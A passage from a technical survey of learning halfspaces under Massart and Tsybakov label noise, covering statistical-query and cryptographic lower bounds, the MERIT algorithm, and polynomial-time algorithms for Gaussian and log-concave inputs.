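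On the hard instance, "always positive" has exactly this target error. The target is negative on the shifted teeth, which contain 99 percent of the negative examples, or 0.99 × 0.49 = 48.5 percent of all inputs. The supervisor labels all of these inputs correctly. A student with unlimited computing time could recover the target from enough of the same labels, because the supervisor has a positive edge at every input.

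The theorem is about the worst-case marginal distribution. After the monomial map, all the inputs lie on a curved m-dimensional surface in a much higher-dimensional space, and there is no reason to expect real data to look like this. A fast algorithm may do much better on an ordinary dataset with the same noise, but if it fits the SQ model, it can't be guaranteed to do so on every dataset.

The theorem is also asymptotic. It requires

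log d / ((log log d)³ × log(1/ζ))

to be at least some unspecified large constant, where ζ is the bound on OPT. Even if that constant were 1, the condition for ζ = 0.01 would hold only when d is above roughly 10⁸⁸⁰. The proof therefore says nothing definite about a problem with a thousand or a million dimensions. Its value is in showing that no efficient SQ algorithm can beat η in every dimension, which is what a polynomial-time guarantee would mean.

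Nasser and Tiegel point out that the problem becomes easy again once OPT is at most of the order of (log d)/d. At this noise rate, the probability that a batch of about d examples has no wrong labels shrinks only polynomially in d, so the student can use Kearns and Li's method of running a noise-free learner on many batches and keeping the best hypothesis. The hard cases come close to this limit, because 2^(−(log d)^a) is only slightly larger than 1/d when a is close to 1.

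### Losing and recovering the constant

*Near-Optimal Statistical Query Hardness* gave the best SQ lower bound before Nasser and Tiegel's result. Its first version, from 2020, ruled out only label errors that shrink as the dimension d grows, at a rate of one over a power of log d. The revised version rules out errors below a constant multiple of η, for any η below 1/2. The value of the constant hardly matters for whether label error can be proportional to OPT, but it matters a great deal when the supervisor is close to chance. At η = 0.49, a constant of 1/5 would not rule out an algorithm with a label error of 10 percent.

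The earlier construction lost the constant because of its tails. It also uses combs, but their teeth widen with distance from the centre until the teeth of A and B overlap and cover the whole line. The two densities are then similar in the tails but not equal. If A could be as low as half of B at some point, negative labels there would be too common for Massart noise, so the construction has to make positive labels more common overall. At η = 0.49, the share of negative labels would have to fall from 49 percent to about 32 percent. Always predicting positive would then give a label error of only about 32 percent, and the lower bound could not exceed that.

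*Near-Optimal Statistical Query Hardness* contains a sharper version for noise bounds near 1/2. It rules out label errors below 1/2 − c, where c must be well above √(1/2 − η). At η = 0.49, the square root is 0.1, so this version cannot rule out any error above 0.40. Nasser and Tiegel avoid this loss by using combs that are identical in the tails, which raises the threshold to 0.49.

*SQ Lower Bounds for Learning Single Neurons with Massart Noise* (2022) gives evidence that the hardness does not come from the enormous range of weights that halfspaces in these constructions may need. It proves a lower bound for halfspaces on bit strings whose weights are all +1 or −1, so that each bit counts equally for or against a positive label. With η = 1/3, no efficient SQ algorithm can reach a label error below one over some power of log d, even when OPT is far smaller. This addresses a question that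 Blum raised in 2003 about simple halfspaces, but the excluded error shrinks as the dimension grows, so the result is much weaker than a bound of 1/3.

### A reduction from cryptography

These results leave open whether some algorithm outside the SQ model could succeed, as Gaussian elimination does for parities. *Cryptographic Hardness of Learning Halfspaces with Massart Noise* (Diakonikolas, Kane and colleagues, 2022) gave the first evidence against this for halfspaces. It shows how to use any sufficiently accurate Massart learner to solve the Learning with Errors (LWE) problem, which cryptographers believe to be hard.

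LWE is closely connected to problems about lattices, which are regular grids of points in many dimensions. It concerns linear equations modulo some number q, in which the unknown is a secret vector r with n entries. Each example consists of a random vector x and the value of x·r modulo q, with a small random error added. If q = 101, r = (3, 7) and x = (20, 50), then x·r is 410, which leaves a remainder of 6, so the example might show 5 or 7 instead. The task is to distinguish such data from data in which the values are completely random.

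Gaussian elimination would recover the secret from about n equations if they had no errors, but small errors build up during elimination until they swamp the answer. Diakonikolas and colleagues assume that no algorithm solves LWE in time 2^(n^a) for any constant a below 1. This is stronger than assuming that no polynomial-time algorithm exists, and they need the stronger assumption because the monomial map increases the dimension so much.

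The reduction turns LWE examples into labelled inputs for a Massart learner. Known techniques first convert the problem to real numbers, so that the entries of x lie between 0 and 1, the secret's entries are all +1 or −1, and y is x·r modulo 1 plus a small error. The main step then creates a comb whose hidden direction is the secret:

1. Choose a small number b and an offset a between 0 and b.
2. Draw LWE examples until one has a value y for which by equals a, to within a small error.
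3. Draw a random Gaussian vector x′ in which each coordinate equals the matching coordinate of bx plus some whole multiple of b.

Because every entry of r is +1 or −1, the product x′·r then equals b·y plus a multiple of b. Apart from small errors, x′·r is therefore always a plus a multiple of b, so x′ lies on one of a set of evenly spaced parallel planes perpendicular to the secret. Changing a shifts these planes along the secret's direction. The reduction uses different mixtures of offsets and spacings for the positive and negative examples, which produces data very similar to the hard instance in *Near-Optimal Statistical Query Hardness*. The monomial map then turns the problem into one about halfspaces.

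If the LWE values are random, there is no secret direction. Positive and negative examples then have almost the same Gaussian distribution, and the label is nearly independent of the input, so no hypothesis can have a low label error. An accurate Massart learner would find a hypothesis with low label error when there is a secret direction. Running the learner and measuring its label error would therefore solve LWE.

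The errors in LWE blur the edges of the teeth, so at some points positive and negative labels become equally likely. Massart noise with a bound below 1/2 doesn't allow this. Diakonikolas and colleagues avoid it by cutting small intervals out of the distribution of negative examples wherever positive and negative examples would mix.

The LWE theorem shows that no polynomial-time algorithm, proper or improper, can achieve a label error below a constant multiple of η, even when OPT is 2^(−(log d)^a) for a constant a just below 1. But the theorem is for η equal to a small constant, and the multiple is unspecified. Data with a small noise bound also satisfy a bound of 0.49, so no fast algorithm can get close to OPT in general at η = 0.49 either. The theorem still doesn't rule out a fast algorithm that achieves, for example, 10 percent label error at η = 0.49. Only the SQ lower bound provides evidence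 against such an algorithm.

No later work seems to have strengthened the cryptographic result to η itself. *A Near-optimal Algorithm for Learning Margin Halfspaces with Massart Noise* (2025) still cites the SQ and LWE results from 2020 to 2022 as strong evidence that η + ε is the best error achievable in polynomial time.

The table compares the lower bounds for Massart halfspaces, where d is the dimension and a is a constant below 1. The SQ bounds hold without unproven assumptions but apply only to SQ algorithms.

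| Source | Label error excluded | Noise bound η | OPT | Basis |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chen and colleagues, 2020 | Below OPT + 2^(−k)/12, for ANDs of k bits | 2^(−ck), very small | About η/2 | SQ |
| *Near-Optimal Statistical Query Hardness*, revised 2021 | Below a constant multiple of η | Any η < 1/2 | 2^(−(log d)^a) | SQ |
| The same, for η near 1/2 | Below 1/2 − c, with c well above √(1/2 − η) | Close to 1/2 | 2^(−(log d)^a) | SQ |
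| Nasser and Tiegel, 2022 | Below η | Any η up to and including 1/2 | 2^(−(log d)^a) | SQ |
| Diakonikolas and colleagues, 2022 | Below a constant multiple of η | A small constant | 2^(−(log d)^a) | LWE is hard; covers all polynomial-time algorithms |
| *SQ Lower Bounds for Learning Single Neurons*, 2022 | Below 1/(a power of log d), even for weights of ±1 | 1/3 | 2^(−(log d)^a) | SQ |

### How much easier than adversarial label noise?

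In 2016, Amit Daniely proved similar results for adversarial label noise. According to *Near-Optimal Statistical Query Hardness*, he showed that no efficient SQ algorithm can guarantee a label error below 1/2 − 1/d^c, for some constant c > 0, even when OPT shrinks almost as fast as a power of 1/d. An adversary who corrupts a vanishing fraction of the labels can therefore prevent any efficient SQ algorithm from doing noticeably better than random guessing.

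Daniely also gave a reduction that covers all polynomial-time algorithms. It assumes that random XOR formulas, which are random systems of equations about the parity of a few bits at a time, are hard to refute. Refuting one in the strong sense he needs means certifying that no assignment satisfies many more than half of the equations. His result covers learners that may output any rule, whereas the earlier NP-hardness results apply to proper learners. More recent results for adversarial label noise assume instead that lattice problems are hard. One from 2023 covers general halfspaces even when the inputs are Gaussian, and *Near-Optimal Cryptographic Hardness of Learning With Homogeneous Halfspaces Under Gaussian Marginals* (2026) extends it to halfspaces whose hyperplanes pass through the origin.

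Hardness took longer to prove for Massart noise than for adversarial label noise because it requires a more complicated pair of combs. Under adversarial label noise, the teeth of B can lie in the gaps of A all the way out. The target's polynomial can change sign only a limited number of times, so beyond some point it stays positive and every negative label is wrong. Adversarial label noise permits this as long as few inputs lie that far out. Under Massart noise, no input may have the wrong label with probability above η, so the two combs must merge in the tails while their moments stay almost unchanged.

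The Massart condition greatly improves what a fast student can guarantee when η is small. At η = 0.01, the known algorithms reach a label error of about 1 percent, whereas an adversary who corrupts fewer than 1 percent of labels can keep an efficient SQ student's error near 50 percent. The advantage shrinks to about one percentage point at η = 0.49. Nasser and Tiegel show that it disappears at η = 1/2, even when only a vanishing fraction of inputs have random labels and the rest are correct. Their theorem also implies that efficient SQ algorithms cannot do noticeably better than guessing under Tsybakov noise, where flip probabilities can be arbitrarily close to 1/2.

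## Tsybakov noise

Massart noise requires the supervisor to beat chance by at least a fixed margin on every input, so a supervisor who almost guesses on a few ambiguous inputs fails the condition, however reliable the other labels are. The Tsybakov condition, which Mammen and Tsybakov proposed in 1999 and Tsybakov refined in 2004, allows flip probabilities arbitrarily close to 1/2 but limits how many inputs can have them.

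As before, an adversary chooses η(x), and each label flips independently with that probability. Call 1/2 − η(x) the edge at x. For every t above 0 and up to 1/2, the condition requires that

P[η(x) ≥ 1/2 − t] ≤ A × t^(α/(1−α)).

The left-hand side is the share of inputs with an edge of t or less. The constant A scales the bound on this share, and the exponent α, which lies between 0 and 1, determines how quickly the bound shrinks as t does. Halving t halves the bound if α = 1/2 and divides it by eight if α = 3/4. Every input has an edge of at most 1/2, so the left-hand side equals 1 at t = 1/2, and A must be at least 2^(α/(1−α)). With the smallest possible A, the share of inputs with an edge of one percentage point or less is at most 27 percent for α = 1/4, 2 percent for α = 1/2, and 0.0008 percent for α = 3/4.

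As α approaches 1, the probability of an input with a small edge approaches 0. *Robust Learning under Strong Noise via SQs* (Anagnostides, Gouleakis and Marashian, 2020) applies the condition only for t up to a cut-off t₀, so the limit is Massart noise with bound 1/2 − t₀. As α approaches 0, the right-hand side approaches A, which is at least 1, so almost any noise with η(x) below 1/2 is allowed. Massart noise with edge γ satisfies the Tsybakov condition for every α if A = γ^(−α/(1−α)). For γ = 0.01 and α = 1/2, this gives A = 100.

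### Labels that get worse near the boundary

Suppose that the edge at x is cz, where z is the distance from x to the target's hyperplane and c is a constant, and that the signed distance has a probability density of at most U. Inputs with an edge of at most t lie within t/c of the hyperplane, on either side, so they have total probability at most 2Ut/c. This is the Tsybakov condition with t to the first power, so α = 1/2 and A = 2U/c.

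For standard Gaussian inputs and a hyperplane through the origin, U is about 0.4. If c = 0.0125, the supervisor is right about 51 percent of the time overall, and A is about 64. Roughly 6 percent of inputs have an edge below 0.001. No Massart bound below 1/2 can hold, because inputs close enough to the hyperplane have noise rates above any such bound. If the edge grew as the square of the distance instead, labels would stay close to random further from the hyperplane, and α would fall to 1/3.

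Logistic regression assumes labels of this kind, since it makes the label of x positive with probability 1/(1 + e^(−s)), where s = w·x + b is the input's score. This probability is 0.51 at a score of 0.04 and 0.98 at a score of 4, and the edge near s = 0 is about |s|/4. As Hanneke and colleagues point out, Massart noise would require every score to be at least a fixed distance from zero, but the Tsybakov condition only requires scores near zero to be rare. If the scores have a standard Gaussian distribution, the Tsybakov condition holds with α = 1/2 and A = 3.2.

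In the similar probit model, the supervisor applies the correct rule but misreads the score by a random Gaussian amount, which is most likely to flip the label when the score is near zero. In *Rare-Tail Statistics For Learning Biased Gaussian Halfspaces with Label Noise*, Mazumdar, Mukherjee and Vardhan (2026) argue that crowdsourced labels behave like this, since annotators tend to agree on typical cases and answer almost at random on ambiguous ones. Random classification noise better describes annotators who answer without looking at the example.

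### How fast the error can fall

Under Massart noise, the target error is at most the excess label error divided by 2γ. This is no help when γ can be zero, but a weaker inequality still holds. Take a hypothesis that is wrong about the target on a fraction r of inputs, and choose t so that A × t^(α/(1−α)) = r/2. At most half of the hypothesis's mistakes can then be on inputs with an edge of t or less. The others make up at least a fraction r/2 of all inputs, and at each of them the hypothesis disagrees with the label more often than the target does, by at least 2t. The excess label error is therefore at least tr. Substituting for t gives

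target error ≤ (2A)^(1−α) × (excess label error)^α.

In the Gaussian example with 51 percent accuracy, guaranteeing a target error of 0.1 this way requires an excess label error of about 0.00008. If the edge were 0.01 at every input, an excess label error of 0.002 would be enough.

As under Massart noise, the student compares rules by their disagreements with n labels, and only the fraction r of examples on which a rule differs from the target matters. For a class of VC dimension d, the random variation in the comparison is therefore about √(rd/n), leaving out constants and logarithms. A rule with excess label error e can pass for the target if e is below this amount. Since r is at most a constant times e^α, the largest such e satisfies

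e ≈ √(e^α × d/n), and hence e ≈ (d/n)^(1/(2−α)).

| α | Excess label error after n labels | At d = 100 and n = 1 million | Labels for target error ε |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | (d/n)^(1/2) | 0.01 | No guarantee |
| 1/2 | (d/n)^(2/3) | 0.002 | d/ε³ |
| 1 | d/n | 0.0001 | d/ε |

The first row is the rate for unrestricted noise, and the last is the rate for Massart noise with a fixed edge. These figures omit A, which is large when the supervisor is weak. With A included, the Gaussian example needs about 1.6 billion labels for a target error of 0.1 at d = 100. A supervisor with an edge of 0.01 everywhere has the same 51 percent accuracy but needs only about 2.5 million. The Gaussian supervisor needs more labels because it is most accurate far from the boundary, where good hypotheses already agree.

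### Removing the logarithm

In 2006, Massart and Nédélec proved that choosing the rule with the fewest disagreements gives an excess label error of about ((d/n) log(n/d))^(1/(2−α)). The best lower bound had no logarithm, which makes it smaller by a factor of about 5.6 at α = 1/2 and n/d = 10,000. The gap remained until August 2026, when Hanneke and colleagues presented a proper learner that reaches (d/n)^(1/(2−α)), up to a constant, for every class of finite VC dimension.

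Their algorithm, MERIT, divides the inputs into regions with different amounts of noise, so that learning in each region is nearly a Massart problem. It can't observe flip probabilities directly, but suppose two rules both have close to the lowest possible label error and disagree on a large set of inputs. At each of those inputs, one of the rules must be wrong about the target. These mistakes barely raise either rule's label error, so the average edge on that set must be small.

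MERIT starts with all inputs as its current region and proceeds as follows:

1. Within the current region, it keeps only the rules whose number of disagreements with the labels is close to the lowest.
2. It looks for two of these rules that differ on a large part of the region, and moves the inputs where they differ into a noisy set. It repeats this with fresh examples until no such pair remains.
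3. On the inputs it hasn't moved, it lists the surviving rules that fit the labels almost as well as the best one.
4. It makes the noisy set its new region and returns to step 1, this time allowing for an edge about half as large.

After about log log(n/d) rounds, it makes a final list for the last noisy set and outputs any rule that is on every list. The target is on every list with high probability, so such a rule normally exists.

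The Tsybakov condition keeps the noisy sets small. With α = 1/2 and n/d = 10,000, the algorithm runs for five rounds, and the last noisy set has probability about 1/20 (ignoring constants). The student can treat the noise there as unrestricted, because this adds only about √(1/20 × 1/10,000) ≈ 0.002 to the excess label error, which matches the overall rate.

The logarithm in each region depends on how large the region is compared with the part where the surviving rules differ. The first region has a large logarithm, but its edge is also large enough to cancel it. Later regions have less edge, but they are much smaller, so their logarithms are small. The total error across all regions stays within a constant factor of the optimal rate.

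That constant grows without limit as α approaches 1, so the result does not contradict the logarithm that Massart noise makes unavoidable for halfspaces. MERIT also needs to know A and α in advance. A lemma in the proof requires the sample size to be at least on the order of

(d + log(1/δ)) × (4(2 − α)/(1 − α))^(8(2−α)/(1−α)).

At α = 1/2, the second factor is 12²⁴, or about 8 × 10²⁵, so the theorem establishes the optimal rate but does not give a practical method. The search over pairs of rules is also not efficient in general. Hanneke and colleagues leave open whether a polynomial-time algorithm can reach the same rate for halfspaces.

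### Fast algorithms for well-behaved inputs

Before 2020, the only known algorithms for halfspaces under Tsybakov noise treated it as adversarial label noise. To reach a target error of ε, they needed a label error within about ε^(1/α) of OPT. This took time exponential in a power of 1/ε^(1/α) for Gaussian inputs, and doubly exponential time for log-concave distributions in general.

*Learning Halfspaces with Tsybakov Noise* (Diakonikolas, Tzamos and colleagues, June 2020) gave the first faster algorithm. It runs in time d^O(log²(1/ε)/α²), which is called quasi-polynomial because the exponent grows only with a power of log(1/ε). *A Polynomial Time Algorithm for Learning Halfspaces with Tsybakov Noise* (Diakonikolas, Kane and colleagues, October 2020) reduced this to (d/ε)^O(1/α), which is polynomial for any fixed α. With ε = 0.01 and α = 1/2, the expression in the exponent falls from about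 85 to 2, ignoring constant factors. Some dependence on 1/α is unavoidable, because every learner needs at least on the order of d/ε^(1/α) examples.

Both algorithms require the target's hyperplane to pass through the origin and the inputs to have mean zero and unit variance in every direction. When the inputs are projected onto any two dimensions (three in the October paper), their density must also stay above one fixed level near the origin, stay below another everywhere, and fall off exponentially far from the origin. All isotropic log-concave distributions meet these conditions.

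Earlier Massart algorithms for such inputs improve a candidate halfspace by focusing on a narrow band around its hyperplane, where it misclassifies a relatively large share of inputs. A Tsybakov adversary can defeat this by moving the flip probabilities of the misclassified inputs closer to 1/2 as the band narrows, so that the inputs in the band that the candidate classifies correctly outweigh them.

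The two 2020 algorithms instead look for a certificate, which is a way of reweighting the inputs that proves a candidate is wrong. Let w\* be the target's weight vector, w the candidate's and T(x) any weighting that is never negative. Then

E[T(x) × y × (w\*·x)] = E[T(x) × |w\*·x| × (1 − 2η(x))] ≥ 0.

The target is the only candidate for which no weighting makes this average negative. For any other candidate, a weighting that keeps only the inputs where it differs from the target makes the average negative.

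For example, let the true vector be w\* = (1, 0) and the candidate be w = (0.8, 0.6). The true label of the input x = (−1, 2) is −1, but the candidate labels it +1 because w·x = 0.4. If the flip probability at x is 0.49, the observed label y averages −0.02. On this input alone, y(w·x) averages −0.008, and the negative sign shows that the candidate is wrong, while y(w\*·x) averages +0.02.

The learner doesn't know where the candidate and the target differ, so it has to search for a weighting. The June algorithm uses semidefinite programming (a form of convex optimisation over matrices) to search over squares of polynomials, restricted to a band around the candidate's hyperplane. The polynomials need degree at least about log(1/ε), and a polynomial of degree k in d variables has about d^k coefficients, so this method can't run in polynomial time.

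The October algorithm uses weightings with only about d parameters. Let θ be the angle between w and w\*, both of length 1, and let v be the unit vector perpendicular to w for which w\* = cos θ × w + sin θ × v. For inputs that the candidate labels positive,

(w\*·x)/(w·x) = cos θ + sin θ × (v·x)/(w·x).

The true label therefore depends only on the ratio (v·x)/(w·x). If the ratio is below −cos θ/sin θ, the candidate is wrong. In the example, v = (0.6, −0.8) and this threshold is −4/3. The input (−1, 2) has a ratio of −5.5, so the candidate is wrong on it. A certificate can therefore consist of the inputs in a band for which this ratio lies in some range of negative values.

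The algorithm still has to find a v that gives a certificate, though it need not be exactly the correct one. It starts from a random direction, which typically has a correlation of about 1/√d with the correct one. If no range of ratios gives a certificate, the algorithm uses the data to improve v and tries again. For log-concave inputs, a better starting direction makes the number of examples (A/ε)^O(1/α²) times a power of d whose exponent no longer depends on α.

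Both papers use online convex optimisation to turn certificates into a learner. Each certificate defines a loss that is high for the rejected candidate and low for the target, and the algorithm uses these losses to choose the next candidate. The average loss of the candidates approaches that of the target, so eventually one of them must be close enough to the target to pass. This guarantee is strong because it bounds the target error itself, whereas under adversarial label noise, SQ algorithms need time d^poly(1/ε) even to get within ε of OPT for Gaussian inputs.

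Neither algorithm covers hyperplanes away from the origin. Mazumdar and colleagues study Gaussian inputs when the hyperplane is so far from the origin that only a small share p of inputs is on one side. Their method averages the inputs with the rarer label and uses the direction of this average to estimate the hyperplane's normal vector. With correct labels and p = 0.01, these inputs are all at least 2.3 standard deviations from the origin along the normal vector. About d/p examples are enough to estimate its direction fairly accurately, compared with about d/p² for the older method of averaging over all examples.

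Probit noise increases this number by at most logarithmic factors, even though labels near the hyperplane are close to random. Inputs that wrongly receive the rare label are mostly near the hyperplane, so they also point in the right direction. Random classification noise is worse for this method because it gives the rare label to inputs at any distance from the hyperplane.

### Arbitrary inputs

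With arbitrary inputs, Tsybakov noise makes halfspaces intractable to learn, as *Testable Learning of General Halfspaces under Massart Noise* (2026) notes. Nasser and Tiegel derive this from their hard Massart instance, where flip probabilities are either 0 or η and the noisy inputs have a total probability of at most ζ. The bound η can be anything up to 1/2, so they set

η = 1/2 − γ, where γ = (ζ/A)^((1−α)/α).

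With this choice, A × γ^(α/(1−α)) = ζ. For t below γ, no input has an edge of t or less. For t between γ and 1/2, only the noisy inputs do, and their probability is at most ζ, and so at most A × t^(α/(1−α)). At t = 1/2, every input has an edge of t or less, and the condition holds if A is at least 2^(α/(1−α)). The hard Massart instance therefore also satisfies the Tsybakov condition.

No efficient SQ algorithm can guarantee a label error noticeably below η, so none can guarantee doing much more than γ better than random guessing. For α = 1/2, A = 2 and ζ = 0.01, γ is 0.005, and the supervisor labels 99 percent of inputs perfectly and is right 50.5 percent of the time on the rest. In a high enough dimension, an efficient SQ student still can't guarantee a label error below about 0.495. Since ζ can shrink towards zero as the dimension grows, no such student can guarantee a fixed advantage over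 random guessing in every dimension.

Nasser and Tiegel summarise this by saying that achieving a label error better than 1/2 is SQ-hard, which is slightly stronger than what they prove. Their ζ shrinks more slowly than any power of 1/d, and so does γ when α is fixed, so the theorem does not rule out an advantage of, for example, 1/d.

Two papers from 2020 make compatible claims about whether such a small advantage is possible, though they seem to disagree. Anagnostides and colleagues say that the guarantee of the 2019 Massart algorithm does not give even a weak learner under Tsybakov noise, while Diakonikolas and colleagues say that the algorithm's approach can be adapted to give one. The guarantee is a label error of η + ε, which is worthless if η is 1/2, but the argument behind it about confident inputs does not use the Massart condition. With λ = 1/2, the target's LeakyReLU loss is at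 most −ρ times the average edge, where ρ is the margin. For α = 1/2 and A = 2, the average edge is at least 1/4, so a margin of 0.1 makes the loss at most −0.025. Some halfspace then has a label error of at most 0.4875 on a region with probability at least 0.025. Predicting the more common label everywhere else gives an overall label error of about 0.4997. No efficient SQ method can boost this to a fixed advantage in general, since that would contradict the lower bound.

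The hardness result based on Learning with Errors also applies to Tsybakov noise, because Massart noise with a fixed edge satisfies the Tsybakov condition when A is large enough. The result does not rule out an algorithm outside the SQ model that does clearly better than random guessing.

Much of the difficulty comes from not knowing which labels are unreliable. Anagnostides and colleagues consider a supervisor who reports each label along with its flip probability. They prove that with this information, the learner can efficiently learn any class under Tsybakov noise that efficient SQ algorithms can learn from correct labels, for any input distribution. On Nasser and Tiegel's hard instance, the learner could discard the few noisy examples and find an accurate halfspace by linear programming.

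## Assumptions about the inputs that make recovery feasible

The hard Massart instances depend on unusual inputs, such as combs along a hidden direction, which an assumption about the marginal distribution can rule out. If the inputs are Gaussian and the target's hyperplane passes through the origin, a polynomial-time student can recover the target to any accuracy from a supervisor with any fixed edge. Recovery takes more computation if the hyperplane is far from the origin, and may be impossible if some labels are coin flips.

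### What Gaussian inputs rule out

In the hard instances, every low-degree average looks the same as under pure noise. This can't happen with Gaussian inputs and a hyperplane through the origin. Let w\* be the target's weight vector, with length 1. Under Massart noise with edge γ,

E[y × (w\*·x)] = E[(1 − 2η(x)) × |w\*·x|] ≥ 2γ × E[|w\*·x|] ≈ 1.6γ.

The student can average y × x over its examples without knowing w\*. The resulting vector has a component of at least about 1.6γ along w\*, which would be zero on average if the labels had nothing to do with the inputs. For γ = 0.01, this lower bound is 0.016, which starts to stand out from random variation after about 4,000d examples.

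The averaged vector may not always point along w\*, because uneven noise can tilt it. Suppose the inputs are two-dimensional Gaussian and the target is positive when x₁ is positive. The labels are always correct where x₁ and x₂ have the same sign, and wrong with probability 0.49 elsewhere. The average of y × x is then about (0.41, 0.39), which is 44 degrees from w\* = (1, 0). Two hyperplanes through the origin disagree on a fraction of Gaussian inputs equal to the angle between them divided by 180 degrees. A student that used the averaged vector as its hypothesis would therefore misclassify 24 percent of inputs, however much data it had.

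### A loss that leads to the target

*Learning Halfspaces with Massart Noise Under Structured Distributions* (Diakonikolas, Tzamos and colleagues, 2020) gave the first algorithm that corrects this tilt in polynomial time for a broad family of inputs. The paper reports that the first polynomial-time algorithm, from 2015, worked only when the inputs were uniform on a sphere and the noise bound η was below about one in a million. A 2016 algorithm handled every η below 1/2 and all log-concave inputs, but its running time was doubly exponential in 1/(1 − 2η).

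Their conditions resemble those of the Tsybakov algorithms. The density of any two-dimensional projection of the inputs must be at least 1/U within distance R of the origin and at most U everywhere. Gaussian inputs satisfy this with R = 1 and U = 10.4.

The student would like to minimise its disagreements with the labels, but that count jumps whenever an input crosses the hyperplane, so it has no useful slope. Diakonikolas and colleagues replace the jump with a smooth curve. For w of length 1, the loss on one example is

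1 / (1 + e^(y(w·x)/σ)).

The parameter σ sets how gradually the loss rises from 0 to 1. Inputs many σ from the hyperplane have a loss close to 0 or 1 that barely changes when w moves, so they can't outweigh the inputs near the boundary as they do with the LeakyReLU loss. The new loss isn't convex, so gradient descent can stop at a stationary point, where the slope is zero, without reaching the minimum. But Diakonikolas and colleagues prove that if σ is small enough, every stationary point is close to w\* or −w\*. The learner can use fresh labels to tell these two vectors apart, because their error rates add up to 1.

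The reason is visible in the plane that contains w and w\*. Suppose the candidate's boundary is a horizontal line and the target's boundary crosses it at the origin at an angle θ. Only inputs in a narrow band around the horizontal line affect the slope of the loss. Far enough from the crossing, each end of the band lies entirely on one side of the target's line, so all inputs at the right end have one true label and all inputs at the left end have the other. Both ends therefore pull the candidate towards the target. Noise can reduce this pull to a fraction 2γ of its full strength but can't reverse it.

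Only inputs near where the candidate and true boundaries cross contribute to the gradient in the wrong direction. For a ramp loss, which rises linearly over a band of width σ, the helpful contribution is at least γR²/(2U) for any σ. The harmful contribution is at most Uσ²/(4 tan²θ), so the helpful one is larger once σ is below a constant times √γ × sin θ.

In the two-dimensional example, the tilted candidate's boundary runs through the two noisy quadrants. Labels average −0.02 at the boundary's upper-left end and +0.02 at its lower-right end. Both averages are small, but they pull the candidate back towards (1, 0).

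The algorithm starts from any vector of length 1. At each step, it draws one example, moves w a little against the gradient, and rescales it to length 1. Leaving out U, R and the tails of the distribution, it reaches target error ε with on the order of

d / (ε⁴ (1 − 2η)¹⁰)

examples. For d = 100, ε = 0.1 and γ = 0.01, this is about 10²³, compared with 2.5 million for a student with unlimited computing time. Halving the edge multiplies the bound by about 1,000, whereas the number of examples actually necessary only quadruples. Diakonikolas and colleagues suggest that such a simple method could be practical, but with a supervisor this weak it would have to do far better than its proven bound.

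The method does not work for every input distribution. For any loss of this general kind, a construction from the 2019 paper on the LeakyReLU algorithm gives a distribution under which the loss has stationary points far from the target.

### Hyperplanes away from the origin

For arbitrary inputs, an extra coordinate that always equals 1 can take the place of a threshold. Inputs with such a coordinate are no longer Gaussian, so a method that relies on Gaussian inputs can't use this trick. Diakonikolas, Kane and colleagues (2021), in *Learning General Halfspaces with General Massart Noise under the Gaussian Distribution*, show that the cost depends on the target's bias b, which is the probability of its rarer label. For any fixed η below 1/2, their algorithm reaches a label error of OPT + ε with

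d^O(log(1/b)) × poly(1/ε)

examples, where poly means a polynomial. If b is below ε, the student can simply always predict the more common label.

The bias determines which averages can reveal the target. Suppose a polynomial p(x) has mean zero and the same sign as the target at every input, as p(x) = w\*·x does for a hyperplane through the origin. The average of y × p(x) is then E[(1 − 2η(x)) × |p(x)|], which is positive under any Massart noise with a fixed edge. The average would be zero if the labels were independent of the inputs.

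Suppose the hyperplane is at distance t from the origin, so the target is positive when z = w\*·x is above t. The polynomial z − t has mean −t, so p needs a higher degree, which lets it take much larger values on the rare side. At t = 1, the cubic (z − 1)(z + 1)² has mean zero and is never positive below 1. No cubic works for a larger t. The table gives the lowest degree of a suitable polynomial and the number of separate averages up to that degree when d = 100.

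| Bias b is at least | Degree needed | Averages up to that degree, at d = 100 |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 1 | 101 |
| 16% | 3 | 180,000 |
| 4.2% | 5 | 97 million |
| 1.0% | 7 | 26 billion |
| 0.2% | 9 | 4.3 trillion |

Below the degree needed, an adversary with a high enough noise bound can make every average match pure noise. Diakonikolas and colleagues use this to prove a matching lower bound. Any statistical query (SQ) algorithm needs either exponentially many queries or averages so precise that estimating them takes d^Ω(log(1/b)) examples. (Ω marks a lower bound up to a constant factor, as O marks an upper bound.)

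The algorithm looks for certificates, which are weightings of the inputs that prove a candidate wrong. Suppose the target is positive on 1 percent of inputs, those with z above 2.33, and the candidate is always negative. With γ = 0.01, the noise can weaken the evidence on the positive side to 2 percent of its strength and leave all negative labels correct. A certificate must therefore give the positive side more than 50 times the weight of the negative side. The weighting e^(cz) does this when c = 4.4, because it has the effect of moving the centre of the Gaussian a distance c along w\*. But the student doesn't know w\*, and searching for the best exponential is infeasible in general. The algorithm instead uses the square of a polynomial of degree about log(1/b), because it can find the coefficients efficiently.

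The running time grows faster than any polynomial in 1/(1 − 2η). Diakonikolas and colleagues leave open how much of that time is necessary when η is very close to 1/2.

### Supervisors who are at chance on some inputs

The same paper covers the case η = 1/2, where some labels may be coin flips. This amounts to assuming only that no rule of any kind has a lower label error than the target. The paper cites evidence that human annotators, especially non-experts, often guess when an example is hard to classify.

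At η = 1/2, the learner can no longer count on recovering the target, so the aim is a label error of OPT + ε. Diakonikolas and colleagues achieve this with d^O(log(1/ε)) examples and a running time with an extra factor of 2^poly(1/ε). For any fixed ε, both are polynomial in d. For arbitrary inputs, however, Nasser and Tiegel showed that efficient SQ algorithms can't do noticeably better than guessing at this noise level.

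Certificates would need a very high degree here, so the algorithm uses averages that are only correlated with the label. It computes averages of degree up to about log(1/ε) in a thin band around its current guess. These give a small set of directions, and a random combination of them has perhaps a one-in-three chance of being a useful correction. The algorithm needs many useful corrections in a row, so its running time is exponential in a power of 1/ε. At those odds, getting twenty in a row would take about 3.5 billion attempts on average.

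A matching SQ lower bound, d^Ω(log(1/ε)), holds even for hyperplanes through the origin. The adversary makes every label a coin flip except in a thin slice of inputs away from the origin, where the target looks like a halfspace with a threshold. For example, if the slice is at distance 1 from the origin along a direction 23 degrees from w\*, only about 1 percent of its inputs have the rarer label. The student again has to learn a biased target, and the inputs outside the slice don't help.

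The guarantee's usefulness to a student depends on how many inputs the supervisor can label. Suppose the supervisor labels 2 percent of inputs by flipping a fair coin and labels the rest correctly. Then OPT is 0.01, and a label error of 0.02 means a target error of at most 0.03.

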